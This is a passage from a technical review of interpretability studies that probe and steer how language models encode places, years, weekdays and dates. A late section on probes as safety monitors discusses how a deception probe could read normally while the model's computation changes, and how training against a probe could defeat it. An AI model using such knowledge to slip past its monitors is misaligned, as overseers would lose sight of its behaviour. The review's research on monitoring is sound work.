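| Space, layer 20, number 7423 | 1.97 | "Europe" five times, "Western", "Southern", two digits of years, the letter "I" |
| Time, layer 18, number 9387 | 2.25 | Nine song or album titles, one person's name |
| Time, layer 19, number 3610 | 1.08 | Seven titles, two digits of years, one person's name |

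The climate codes "Aw" and "Am" stand for tropical savanna and tropical monsoon in the Köppen classification. Neuron 7573 may therefore track the tropics rather than latitude, and neuron 7423 behaves much like a feature for Europe. These findings fit a model that locates places by region at least as well as one that locates them by coordinates.

The time neurons are harder to interpret. In a typical case, the missing word is an album's title, in a sentence about a single "released in June 1993 as the fourth single from the album". Knowing the period could help the model choose between a singer's albums, since they come from different years. But a neuron that responded to writing about pop music would produce a similar list. Gurnee and Tegmark give no lists for ordinary neurons, and for many of those, the ten worst cases from a large body of text might also look bad.

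### Sharpening and disturbing a city's coordinates

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether a model uses a city's coordinates to name its country. They trained probes on GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the latitude and longitude of cities in 100 countries. They prompted the model with a city and its region followed by "is located in the country of", and counted its answer as correct if the most likely next token began the country's name.

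They edited the activation at the last token of the city's name in layer 12, the middle of the model. The edit follows the gradient of the probe's error $L$, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation $h$ would increase that error fastest:

$$h' = h \mp \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

The minus sign sharpens the encoded location by moving the probe's prediction closer to the true coordinates, while the plus sign disturbs it by moving the prediction away. The researchers repeated each edit 80 times.

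Sharpening raised the model's accuracy by 0.0018, or about two cities in a thousand. The share of cities for which the right country was among the five most likely tokens rose by 0.0035. Repeating the experiment 100 times gave almost the same gains, so they are real but tiny. Disturbing the location reduced both measures to nearly zero. On average, the right country's score, before conversion to a probability, rose by 0.012 after sharpening and fell by 9.25 after disturbing.

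Chen and colleagues suggest that sharpening helps so little because the model was already close to its best. Another possible explanation is that the two edits differ greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error by a constant factor. If sharpening multiplies it by 0.95, disturbing multiplies it by 1.05. After 80 steps, sharpening would reduce an initial error of 10 degrees of latitude to about 0.2 degrees, while disturbing would increase it to about 500, far beyond the maximum latitude of 90. The arithmetic differs for the nonlinear probes they also trained and for their loss based on distances on a globe. Moving an activation that far from its normal range could ruin the model's prediction of the next word whether or not the model uses coordinates, and they did not compare this edit with a random one of equal size.

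They did use random noise in an easier test, where it made no difference. They trained a separate classifier to predict the country from the last layer's activations, and edited the activations in an earlier layer. Moving Tokyo toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its prediction. It is clear in this test which answers should gain, but the classifier may rely on information that the model ignores when choosing a word. If the same edit had made GPT-Neo say that Tokyo is in Argentina, that would have been much better evidence than a general collapse in accuracy.

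### Shifting a birth year

The evidence is better for years that models recall. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2 models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded the activation at the last token of the name. They fitted a regression from these activations to the model's own answers, correct or not, because they wanted to find what determines the answer.

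They used partial least squares, a form of regression that finds a few directions, called components, along which the activations vary together with the answers. The first component weights each coordinate of the activation by its covariance with the answer. In the earlier two-axis example, it would be the diagonal between the precise axis and the noisy one. A push of length 1 along it would change the model's answer by 0.71, compared with 0.04 along the unpenalised probe's direction. So this method has a better chance of finding a direction that affects the output, even though it uses no information about the later layers.

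Heinzerling and Inui fitted it to 1,000 well-known people or places for each of six properties. In the 13B model, seven components predict the stated birth year with an $R^2$ of 0.91. They then added each component, at 80 different strengths, to the activations for 100 people or places they had not used in the fit. The strengths covered the range of values found in the training examples, so each single edit was of roughly natural size. To stop later layers from compensating, they applied each edit in five neighbouring layers around 30% of the way through the model, and at up to four tokens. Since the residual stream carries each edit forward, the combined change may have been larger than any that occurs naturally.

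These are the 13B model's answers for Karl Popper, who was born in 1902. Strengths of −1 and 1 are the ends of the range.

| Strength | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
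| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Component 5 shifts the year most consistently, although component 1 is the best single predictor. Even with component 5, the answers change in jumps, and weak and strong backward edits give nearly the same year. The rank correlation of 0.98 reflects only the order of the answers, and would be equally high if the strongest edit moved the model's answer for Popper's birth year by three years instead of 110.

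Over the 100 test cases, the average rank correlation between intervention strength and the model's answer was 0.84 for birth year and 0.90 for the year a person started work. It was 0.88 for elevation but only 0.55 for longitude, which is surprising because longitude is much easier to read from the activations ($R^2$ of at least 0.79, compared with 0.43 for elevation). Longitude's lower correlation may be partly due to its wrapping around at 180 degrees, which disrupts any ranking. Even so, the results suggest that a property's readability is a poor guide to how well one can edit it.

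The main weakness is that the edits also change the answers to other questions. Pushing along a birth-year component changes the stated year of death, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Some of this is expected, because people rarely live beyond 100. But in the 13B model, the average correlation for properties the edit was not meant to change, including unrelated ones such as population, was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the intended property. In the 7B model, the figures were 0.53 and 0.65. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a shared subspace for small and large numbers, which it converts into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. If so, much of the effect on birth years could come from making a number larger, without involving a representation of time.

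An edit to the population of Zittau, a town in Germany, illustrates the problem. At half strength, it raises the model's answer from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, about the population of the Earth. The edit seems to have pushed the answer toward a large population, mostly regardless of what kind of place Zittau is.

### Finding the curve of release years

Pushing an activation in a fixed direction can only move it along a straight line, but the theory of word co-occurrence predicts that years lie on a curve. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, by Alexander Modell, presents the Manifold Probe, a method for finding such a curve, and uses it to steer Llama-2-7B toward particular years.

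Whereas an ordinary probe always predicts the year $z$ itself, the Manifold Probe also chooses its target. It looks for whichever function $f$ of the year is easiest to predict from the activations $x_i$, by minimising

$$\sum_i \left(f(z_i) - w\cdot x_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda_w\|w\|_2^2 + \lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

The first two terms are ridge regression, with $b$ as the constant offset. The last term penalises functions that bend sharply, since a jagged function could overfit to which works happen to come from which year. The function must also have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise the method could choose $f = 0$ and predict it perfectly. After finding the best function, the method finds the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.

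One way to solve the problem is to alternate between two ordinary regressions. The researcher starts with any function of the year and fits weights that predict it from the activations. The researcher then fits a smooth function of the year to those predictions, rescales it to variance 1, and repeats both steps with the new function. With each round, the parts of the function that the activations predict poorly shrink relative to the rest, until only the most predictable function remains.

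Suppose a model stored only the decade of each work, as seven separate and equally clear labels. If the works were spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, an ordinary probe could assign each decade its midpoint and predict the year with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so the model would appear to store a timeline. The Manifold Probe would find six functions, all equally readable and all nearly flat within each decade. If a model stored the year along a single straight line, the method would find only one function, the year itself.

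In Llama-2-7B, the most readable function is very close to the year, but several others are readable too, so the model represents years as neither a single line nor a plain list of decades. Modell also combined the top five functions into new ones that are each large for only a few years. These roughly pick out individual decades, but predicting them gives an $R^2$ of only 0.34 to 0.44, so the decades overlap a great deal. A similar analysis of US places gives functions concentrated in individual states, which again suggests a mixture of a map and a list of regions.

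The second stage turns the functions into a curve in activation space. For each function $f_k$, the method computes the direction $u_k$ in which activations shift when the function rises, and adds these directions up:

$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1f_1(z) + u_2f_2(z) + u_3f_3(z) \qquad\qquad u_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_k(z_i)\,(x_i - \bar{x})$$

The result $\hat\phi(z)$ is the typical difference between the activation for a work from year $z$ and the average activation $\bar{x}$. The directions $u_k$ are covariances, like the first component in Heinzerling and Inui's method, so they also avoid the main problem with steering along a probe's weights.

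### Steering toward 70 different years

For the steering test, Modell took 200 works from each decade, 1,400 in all, that he had not used to fit the curve. The prompts asked when a work came out. At the last token of the title, he added the vector for a target year, multiplied by 100:

$$x' = x + 100\,\hat\phi(z)$$

He did this separately in each of the model's 32 layers and for each of 70 target years, which makes 2,240 edited runs per work and over three million in total. The score was the probability that the model would answer with a year within two years of the target. If the edits had no effect and the model always gave the same year, that year would be within range of about five of the 70 targets, so the baseline is an average score of about 7%.

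The edited model gives much more probability to the target years, though Modell claims only "some success" in controlling the answer. The effect varies widely with the target and peaks at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade the work comes from. It drops sharply after layer 15, and from layer 20 onward the edits don't change the scores. Except for targets in the 1950s, the edits hardly change the probability that the model answers with any year.

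This is the most specific result on recalled dates. Modell did not test random vectors of the same length, but the 70 vectors partly control for one another because they all lie in the same three-dimensional subspace and lead to different answers.

#### Readable after it stops mattering

Whether an intervention changes the answer depends on where it is made. In layer 25, for example, a probe can still read the release year from the title's last token nearly as well as it can halfway through the model, but replacing the year there has no effect on the answer. This is probably because attention has by then copied whatever the model needs from the title to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

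Gurnee and Tegmark's main scores come from 60% of the way through the layers, or around layer 19 in the 7B model. So they measured the timeline at a depth where editing it at the title has almost stopped working for this kind of question. Their time neuron is also in layer 19, but they held it fixed at the end of the prompt too, which may be why it could still change the decade.

#### A push of 100 times the normal size

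The multiplier of 100 is the most questionable part of the design. If the curve is accurate, changing a song from 1975 to 1995 should only require adding $\hat\phi(1995) - \hat\phi(1975)$, with no multiplier. Modell instead leaves the original year in place and adds a vector long enough to overwhelm it. Grant and colleagues already had doubts about experiments that multiplied feature values by 15. Llama-2 also rescales activations to a standard size before each block processes them, so a very long added vector weakens everything else the activation encodes about the song. The model still answers with a year, but this is only partly reassuring because the rest of the prompt calls for one.

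The multiplier also makes the shape of the curve important. On a curve, the vectors for 1995 and 2005 point in different directions, and multiplying them by 100 doesn't change those directions. On a straight line through the average, the two vectors would point the same way and differ only in length, and the model could hardly distinguish them once both were enormous. Successful steering toward separate years therefore suggests that the model's later layers respond to the vector's direction, and so to the bend in the curve.

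It is less certain what the vectors contain. The method assumes that a work's date is independent of everything else about it, but this is false of popular culture. Works from the 1990s differ from those of the 1960s in genre, in their creators' names and in the mix of songs, films and books. Some of these differences end up in $\hat\phi(1995)$ because it is an average over works from around 1995. The model might be inferring a date from an activation that now resembles nineties hip-hop. Asking the edited model about the genre, or about a number that isn't a year, would help to show whether the edit changes more than the date. The question about another number is especially relevant because Heinzerling and Inui found large side effects in this same 7B model.

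### Positions and years stated in the prompt

Interventions are easier to interpret when the prompt states the quantity, because the researcher knows where in the prompt the information appears. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) used sentences such as "The cup is above the table", with 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising when the sentence contains the word "above".

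They argue that the six relations form three axes, with "above" opposite "below" and so on. The evidence depends heavily on a projection. In the full activation space at layer 24, the directions for "above" and "below" are about 63 degrees from being exact opposites, and those for "in front of" and "behind" are about 84 degrees from it. After a principal component analysis of the probe directions, the gaps shrink to 12 and 6 degrees, but a projection fitted to only a few directions can easily make them look closer to opposite than they are in the full space.

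They then added each relation's direction to the model's activations and asked it where the object was.

| Relation added | Answers that named it, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front of | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall success rate is 74.3%, but Tehenan and colleagues added the vector at the last token, just before the model answered. A vector that only made the word "above" more likely would score 100% without moving any object in the model's representation of the scene. A better test would edit the activation at the word "cup" and ask what is underneath it, since the correct answer would then be the table, not the name of the direction.

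They also report no results for random vectors, and this comparison can matter a lot. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that take images as well as text. They estimated a vector for each position in an image by averaging over many objects, then added it to the activation at an object's name. In the typical model, this reversed about 64% of answers to questions about left and right, while random vectors of the same length reversed 29.5%. The position vectors clearly have a specific effect, but the 64% figure alone greatly overstates it.

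#### Comparing two years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how a model uses a year in a comparison. They gave GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model, prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Their score is the total probability of later years minus that of the start year and earlier ones. GPT-2 small scores 81.7%.

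To find the parts of the model responsible, they replaced the start year with one ending in 01 and fed the altered prompt to selected components while the others received the original. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 will then do so for years after 01, and the score will fall. They found a circuit, a small set of connected components that performs the task. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and the feedforward blocks in layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. No single neuron makes the comparison, but in the one block they examined closely, the summed outputs of the ten most important neurons roughly reproduce it.

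When only the circuit received the true start year, the model still scored 72.7%. The score fell to −36.6% when the circuit received the altered year and the rest of the model received the true one, meaning that the model favoured years up to the start year. These results are good evidence that the model normally relies on the circuit, and none of the steering experiments can provide such evidence.

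But it provides little evidence about the geometry of the years. In the activations that enter the feedforward blocks, the start years lie in order along an arc. Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions of this arc and found little change in performance. When they used LEACE to erase all linearly readable information about the year from the attention heads' output, the score was still 64.7%, about four-fifths of the original. The heads may be transmitting a label for each year, which the later blocks use to look up which years are greater. Each head's output raises the start year above every other token in the vocabulary, as such a label would.

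The circuit isn't specific to time, either. GPT-2 uses most of it to complete a price range that starts at "$17" plus two more digits. The circuit also activates on prompts about a war that "ended" in one year and "started" in another, so GPT-2 predicts that the war started after it ended. A model can evidently use a year in a prompt as a two-digit number, without representing earlier and later.

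### What steering leaves open about normal use

The experiments on recalled years show that putting a different year into Llama-2's middle layers is sufficient, at least some of the time, to change its answer about a birth or a release. The later layers are therefore sensitive to these directions. The evidence for recalled places is much weaker, because Chen and colleagues' large effect has no adequate control and their well-targeted effect concerns a separate classifier.

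A steering test can show that editing a direction is sufficient to change a model's answer, even if the model hardly ever relies on that direction. Suppose that a memory specific to one song gives the correct year a lead of 8 points over every other year, in the scores that the model converts to probabilities. The curve of years adds only 0.2 points to years near the one it encodes, so deleting it would leave the answer unchanged. But if a researcher added another year's vector at 100 times its normal size, and the effect grew in proportion, it would add 20 points to the wrong years and override the memory.

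Popper's birth year behaves a little like this. For components 1 and 2, the answer stays at exactly 1902 under a weak forward push and changes only under a stronger one. The precision of the answers also suggests that the model uses something besides the readable year. An $R^2$ of 0.91 leaves a typical error of about 30% of the spread in birth years, which is too coarse to tell 1902 from 1903. A model that gives the exact year must be using more detailed information. This could be information about the individual person, or information in a form that a few linear components don't capture. The coarse year might still help by narrowing the answer to a period.

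To help distinguish these cases, a researcher could delete the curve that represents the year at every token of a title, in all layers up to about 15, and then ask the model for the release date and the singer. If the model relies on the curve, it should make larger errors about the date but still name the right singer. If it relies on a separate memory, neither answer should change much, except perhaps for obscure works where the memory is weak. None of these studies ran such a test for a recalled year or place.

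## Calendar arithmetic: readable dates and the subspaces that matter

Calendar questions state the date in the prompt, and the right answer changes in a known way when the date does. Two groups have used such questions to test whether models use a circular representation of time. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues changed models' answers by moving the representation of a weekday or month around a circle in the activations. Fadnavis and colleagues removed the directions from which a probe reads a calendar date, and the answers hardly changed. Both results can be correct, because a model's answers can respond to changes along the circle without depending on the directions the probe reads.

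### Adding days and months

Engels and colleagues gave each model 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 like "Four months from January is". These cover every starting day or month and every number of steps up to a full cycle. A model got a question right if it scored the correct day or month higher than all the others.

| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
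| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2's activations contain circles for both days and months, but the model does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic. A model can evidently have the geometry that word co-occurrence produces without being able to calculate with it. The two larger models solve most of the calendar problems but fail on equivalent problems written as modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

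Mistral's errors look like those of a model that represents days and months as positions on a scale. Of its 37 wrong answers, 30 are exactly one day or one month too early, though counting the starting day as day one would produce the same error. Llama's 20 wrong answers on weekdays are all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and 11 are Tuesday, which looks more like falling back on a default.

### Moving a weekday around the circle

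To test whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues edited the activation at the token for the starting day or month. They reduced the activations to their five largest principal components and trained a probe to predict each day's point on a circle of radius 1. To turn Monday into Thursday, they replaced the activation with

$$x' = \bar{x} + W^{T}P^{+}\left(c - PW\bar{x}\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all the questions, $W$ projects onto the five components, $P$ is the probe and $c$ is Thursday's point on the circle. The pseudoinverse $P^{+}$ gives the smallest change in the five components that makes the probe output Thursday's point. The edited activation is therefore the average activation plus a shift within a single plane, so it keeps nothing that marked the original day as Monday.

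In the early layers, this edit changed the scores almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about Thursday. In layer 8 of Mistral, the answer that fits the new day scored an average of 2.58 points higher than the original answer, equivalent to odds of about 13 to 1. The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the end of the prompt. These figures are average differences in scores, so they don't measure how often the model's answer changed.

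The probe learned its plane from the same questions that the researchers then used to test their edits, so it may have overfitted. To check, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They trained it on general text and grouped similar directions, and in one group the weekdays formed a circle. Editing in that group's plane in layer 8 gave the new answer an average lead of 2.01 points. Two layers earlier, the same plane gave a lead of 2.32, whereas the ordinary probe's layer-8 plane had no effect. Because the autoencoder's plane came from general text and worked in both layers, it is unlikely to be an artefact of the 49 prompts.

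They also moved the activation to points in the plane that no real weekday occupies, at 100 different angles and at distances from the centre of up to twice the normal radius. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the later layers use the angle to determine the day. This is a more demanding test than swapping one known day for another.

#### Sufficient, but perhaps not necessary

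The edit replaces the rest of the activation with an average, so it shows that the circle is enough for the later layers to identify the starting day, but not that the model depends on the circle when all the other information is present. In another version, Engels and colleagues patched all five components and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The effect was usually smaller, so the rest probably contains information about the day that also affects the model's answer. They give this kind of backup information as their reason for averaging out the rest.

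Patching showed that attention heads move the starting day and the number of steps to the end of the prompt, where feedforward blocks compute the answer in roughly layers 20 to 25. The answer also lies on a circle, but the leading principal components don't reveal it. The circle appeared in Mistral only after the researchers subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day alone and from the number of steps alone.

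It is less clear whether the circle is continuous. In layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than plain "Monday" does, and "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), whose title suggests a different shape, revisits the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B. One experiment uses 6,720 prompts that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the days form a continuous ring, a prompt split between Monday and Wednesday might produce an activation on the ring at Tuesday. If each day has its own spoke, the activation would fall inside the circle, between the two days. Neither kind of prompt requires a calculation, so the positions show only what the model encodes.

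### Counting the days between two dates

Fadnavis and colleagues tested models on harder questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, gets 42% of them right. They trained a probe to predict the sine and cosine of the day of the year, using 365 dates in ten sentence templates. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.981 at layer 1 of 26, the layer they chose for the intervention.

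Removing the probe's subspace from that layer lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, about as little as removing a random one. Then they trained a four-dimensional subspace on 232 duration questions and removed it while the model answered 100 others. Accuracy fell to zero. They ran the same experiment on three more models:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Trained subspace removed | Random subspaces removed |
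|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 6% | 51.0% |

This comparison includes no figures for removing the probe's subspace from the other three models. It therefore replicates the damage from removing the trained subspace, but not the central finding that the model can do without the probe's subspace.

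In Gemma 2 2B, the erasure methods INLP and LEACE, which remove what linear probes can read, didn't lower accuracy either, so that finding doesn't depend on one way of fitting a probe. Removing the four largest principal components lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, although they weren't chosen for any connection with dates.

The pattern was similar when the same model had to find a position on a number line after a move of a given number of steps, and when it had to add two single-digit numbers.

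| Task | Normal accuracy | Probe's subspace removed | Trained subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days between two dates | 42% | 41.4% | 0% |
| Position after a move | 20% | 26% | 0% |
| Single-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 32% |

The tests have only 60 questions about positions and 25 sums. The model initially gets 12 of the position questions right, and the gain of six percentage points from removing the probe's subspace amounts to three or four more correct answers. A task on naming countries' capitals was dropped because Gemma scored 0% on 50 questions. That score is surprising for questions as easy as the capital of France and may indicate a problem with the prompts or the scoring.

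### The proposed circuit

Fadnavis and colleagues also suggest that some attention heads let the model step from month to month, and that feedforward blocks then convert the calendar position into a duration. For every attention head, they used the average activation for each day of the year to calculate how strongly the head would attend from one date to another. For 24 heads in Gemma 2 2B, this attention peaked strongly at a fixed number of days between dates, mostly about 30 or 61, which is roughly one or two months. They found the same distances in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and no peak at seven days in either model.

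There is some evidence that the heads play a role, since removing the top ten together lowers accuracy by 17.2 points, although removing any one of them has no effect. However, the heads' ranking by strength of preference is almost uncorrelated (0.035) with their ranking by estimated effect on the answer. The scan for preferred distances also flags 133 heads in an untrained Pythia model and only 62 in the same model after training, so a head can pass the scan without having learned anything about months.

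The evidence for the second stage is how much of each feedforward block's output falls in the two subspaces. In layer 19, the output overlaps with the probe's subspace 4.3 times as much as expected by chance, and in layer 20 it overlaps with the trained subspace 3.2 times as much as expected by chance. These overlaps support a conversion from "when" to "how long" only if the trained subspace carries duration and the directions fitted in layer 1 still represent the same thing nearly twenty layers later.

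### What the date probe could read

An $R^2$ of 0.981 sounds as if the probe knows the date almost exactly, but the name of the month is nearly enough to reach it. Suppose a probe can recognise the twelve months and nothing else, and predicts the average point of each month. On a circle of 365 days, a month covers about 30 degrees, or 15 degrees (0.262 radians) on either side of its middle. The share of the variation that such a probe accounts for is

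$$R^2 = \left(\frac{\sin 0.262}{0.262}\right)^2 \approx 0.977$$

The actual probe's remaining errors are typically around a week. A model that answers exactly 99 needs both dates to the day, so it must have more precise information than this probe extracts. That information is readily available in the prompt, which contains the words "March 15th".

This helps explain how Fadnavis and colleagues could read dates from an untrained Pythia 1.4B with an $R^2$ of 0.956. An untrained network still assigns a different vector to each token, and random layers scramble these vectors but leave them distinguishable, so a linear probe can learn where each month belongs on the circle. The data split makes this easier because, at least in the Gemma experiments, nearly every date in the test set also appears in the training set in a different sentence.

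The probe could already read the date, but the geometry that makes January close to December develops during training. The share of the similarity between dates that follows a single yearly cycle rose from 0.002 to 0.063.

The untrained network scores high on dates in the prompt because it can pass them on, but it has no information about when a song came out beyond what the spelling of the title reveals. A high score on recalled facts, such as release years and the locations of cities, therefore at least shows that the model learned something from its training data.

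### A subspace chosen for maximal damage

Fadnavis and colleagues found the trained subspace by removing its contents, whereas standard Distributed Alignment Search swaps them.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of the training objective. The main text and the pseudocode describe minimising the model's loss on the right answer while the subspace is missing:

$$\mathcal{L}(U) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p\,(a_i \mid x_i - U^{T}Ux_i)$$

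Taken literally, this would find the four dimensions the model can most easily do without, and removing them should barely reduce accuracy. But a supplement describes the optimisation as "ablation-maximising" and gives final losses of −71.1, −105.3 and −118.7 for subspaces of two, four and six dimensions. An average of negative log probabilities cannot be negative, so the researchers probably reversed the sign and searched for the subspace whose removal makes the right answer as improbable as possible.

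If so, the collapse to 0% is partly what the training was designed to produce. The result still means something, since the collapse also occurred on questions outside the training set. But a model can stop giving the right answer for many reasons, and the search selects for the most extreme failure.

The size of the loss suggests damage to much more than the model's information about the dates. A model that had neither date but guessed evenly among 365 possible durations would have a loss of $\log 365$, or about 5.9. A loss of 105.3 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about $10^{-46}$, far below the $1/365$ it would get from guessing.

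Removing the trained subspace also takes away far more of the activation than removing a random one. The trained subspace contains about 19% of the activation's length, compared with 4% for a random subspace and 3% for the probe's. In squared length, which is the relevant measure for variance, it contains more than twenty times as much as a random subspace. Fadnavis and colleagues argue that a general disturbance can't explain the collapse, because removing the probe's subspace or a random one does no harm, but both of those disturbances are small. Removing the largest principal components causes an 18.5-point drop, which suggests that a larger disturbance can do considerable harm.

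### Duration or answer format

Removing the trained subspace stops Gemma from beginning its answers with an integer, so the subspace may carry the format of the answer instead of the duration. Without the cue that a number should come next, the model's accuracy would be zero even if it had correctly computed the number of days.

Other results also suggest that the subspace doesn't carry the duration itself. In layer 1, the dictionary features most closely aligned with it respond to forms of the verb "to be", which Fadnavis and colleagues interpret as part of the sentence frame that introduces a duration. They find features for units of time only near the end of the model. Intervening on the subspace reduces accuracy from 36% to 0% on questions phrased like those in training, but only from 17.5% to 8.5% on a second set of templates. The phrasing should matter less if the subspace carried the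 duration.

There is good evidence against a simple version of this explanation, in which the subspace controls the general ability to produce numbers. Removing the subspace had no effect on accuracy on 80 addition questions and 80 counting questions, all of which need a number as the answer, though accuracy on 80 questions that involve taking items away fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. In a separate check, the model's most likely next word stayed the same on every trivia question and on 85% of ordinary sentences. The subspace could still control something narrower, such as recognising from these particular templates that a number of days comes next.

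Some evidence also links the subspace to dates, since the token directions closest to it include those for January, February and March, as well as numerals. The subspace might contain both answer format and date information, and a test that removes the whole subspace at once cannot separate their effects.

#### The site of the intervention

The location of the edit also limits the conclusion about the probe. Fadnavis and colleagues chose layer 1 because it suited the probe, but they estimate that layer 24 has the largest effect on the answer. Their implementation notes also place the edit at the "pre-token position", apparently the last token before the answer. If so, the edit left the activations at the tokens for "March 15th" and "June 22nd" unchanged, and attention heads in later layers could still collect both dates from there.

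We can still conclude that the probe's directions were unnecessary at that site in Gemma 2 2B. The INLP and LEACE results strengthen this conclusion, and the case is a clear example of a readable quantity that the model did not need. The model may still use a circular date representation elsewhere, particularly at the tokens that state the dates.

These results are largely compatible with the weekday experiments because the two studies tested different things. Engels and colleagues edited the token that names the day and used averaging to remove any backup copies of the information, so they tested whether the circle could determine the answer. Fadnavis and colleagues left all the backups in place and tested whether the model could still do the task without the probe's subspace. A representation can determine the answer in the first test but be unnecessary in the second if the model has the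 same information in another form. The seven weekdays are also easier to tell apart on a circle than dates are, because neighbouring dates are less than one degree apart.

### What the 88-degree angle adds

Fadnavis and colleagues emphasise that the probe's subspace is about 88 degrees from the trained one, and they describe the probe as "orthogonal to the model's actual computation". But, as calculated earlier, a random subspace would typically be just as far from the trained one. The angle can detect overlap, since subspaces that they trained from different random starting points were between 12 and 34 degrees apart.

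The lack of overlap is also limited evidence, because its interpretation depends on what the trained subspace represents. If that subspace carries the answer format, there is no reason to expect a date probe to align with it. The same applies to the other six probes, including those for the month, the season and the day of the week, whose angles to the subspace were all close to the random angle.

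They look for a deeper explanation in *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which divides each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. The trained subspace overlaps with the predictable part about seven times as much as expected by chance. But this is only about 3% of the overlap it would have if it lay entirely within that part, so most of the subspace remains unexplained.

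### The swap that would settle it

The swap of start dates described earlier, from 15 March to 1 March, could separate duration from answer format, because both questions have the same wording and have numeric answers. The answer should change from 99 to 113 if the trained subspace carries the start date or the duration, and stay at 99 if it carries only the format.

A second swap would test the answer format directly. The source question could mention the same two dates but ask which comes first, so that the answer should begin with a month. If the model then begins its answer to the duration question with a month, the subspace carries information about what kind of answer to give.

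Researchers should also run both swaps on the probe's subspace, at the date tokens and at the end of the prompt, in several layers. The start date should be available at its own token in early layers, but the model can compute the duration only after combining the two dates. A failed swap at the last token in layer 1 would be hard to interpret, because information about the dates may not have reached that token yet.

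Engels and colleagues state the general form of this test in an appendix. A subspace counts as a representation for a set of questions if replacing its contents in any question with those from any other always produces the other question's answer. They did not use this as their main definition because it requires a particular set of prompts, and they wanted to search for features without first choosing a task. The nearest equivalent in the duration study is an attempt to restore Qwen's accuracy by inserting date information from Gemma's subspace. This recovered 2.9% of the lost accuracy, not significantly more than when the researchers shuffled the dates. Little can be inferred from this result about what the subspace carries within either model, because different models need not use matching coordinates.

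### Probes as safety monitors

Some researchers have proposed running linear probes while a model is in use, to detect deception, harmful intent or dangerous knowledge. Fadnavis and colleagues warn that if a probe reads a direction the model does not use, its output could look normal while the underlying computation changes. In an adversarial test, the date probe's reading stayed close to the correct date while the contents of the trained subspace changed greatly. They recommend that anyone who proposes a probe as a safeguard also report its angle to a causally important subspace and the effects of removing both, with random subspaces for comparison.

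The general point is sound, and removing the probe's direction is an easy check. But a monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour under the conditions in which people will use the monitor, whether or not that signal causes the behaviour. A date probe could reliably identify which date a prompt mentions and still be useless for detecting errors in the subtraction.

The experiments also provide little evidence about deception. They involve arithmetic in models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the argument that the probe misses the computation relies on a trained subspace whose contents are uncertain. Fadnavis and colleagues trained a probe as a "deception monitor" and found it 88.4 degrees from that subspace, but almost any small subspace would be about as far from the probe. Their adversarial test requires access to the model's activations, which someone who can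 only type prompts does not have.

The warning is more serious if developers train a model against the probe that monitors it. Training could then change the direction the probe reads without changing the behaviour, most easily when the behaviour does not depend on that direction. To test for this, researchers would need to retrain the model against the probe and check whether the probe still predicts what the model does.

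## Time elapsed and order of events within a text

A model reading a long document may have to keep track of quantities that the text never states, such as how many characters are already on the current line or which of two scenes came first. Researchers have edited several such quantities inside a model, and the output changed as expected. But in one careful study, the edit changed what a classifier read from the activation and had almost no effect on what the model predicted next.

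### Two timers in one document

Zhang and Marin-Llobet ran that study on the documents introduced earlier, which switch between English and German every three sentences. The documents also change topic every four sentences, between a house and a field. Each has 48 sentences of four words. A timer counts the sentences since the last switch of language, and another counts the sentences since the last change of topic. Here is part of one document:

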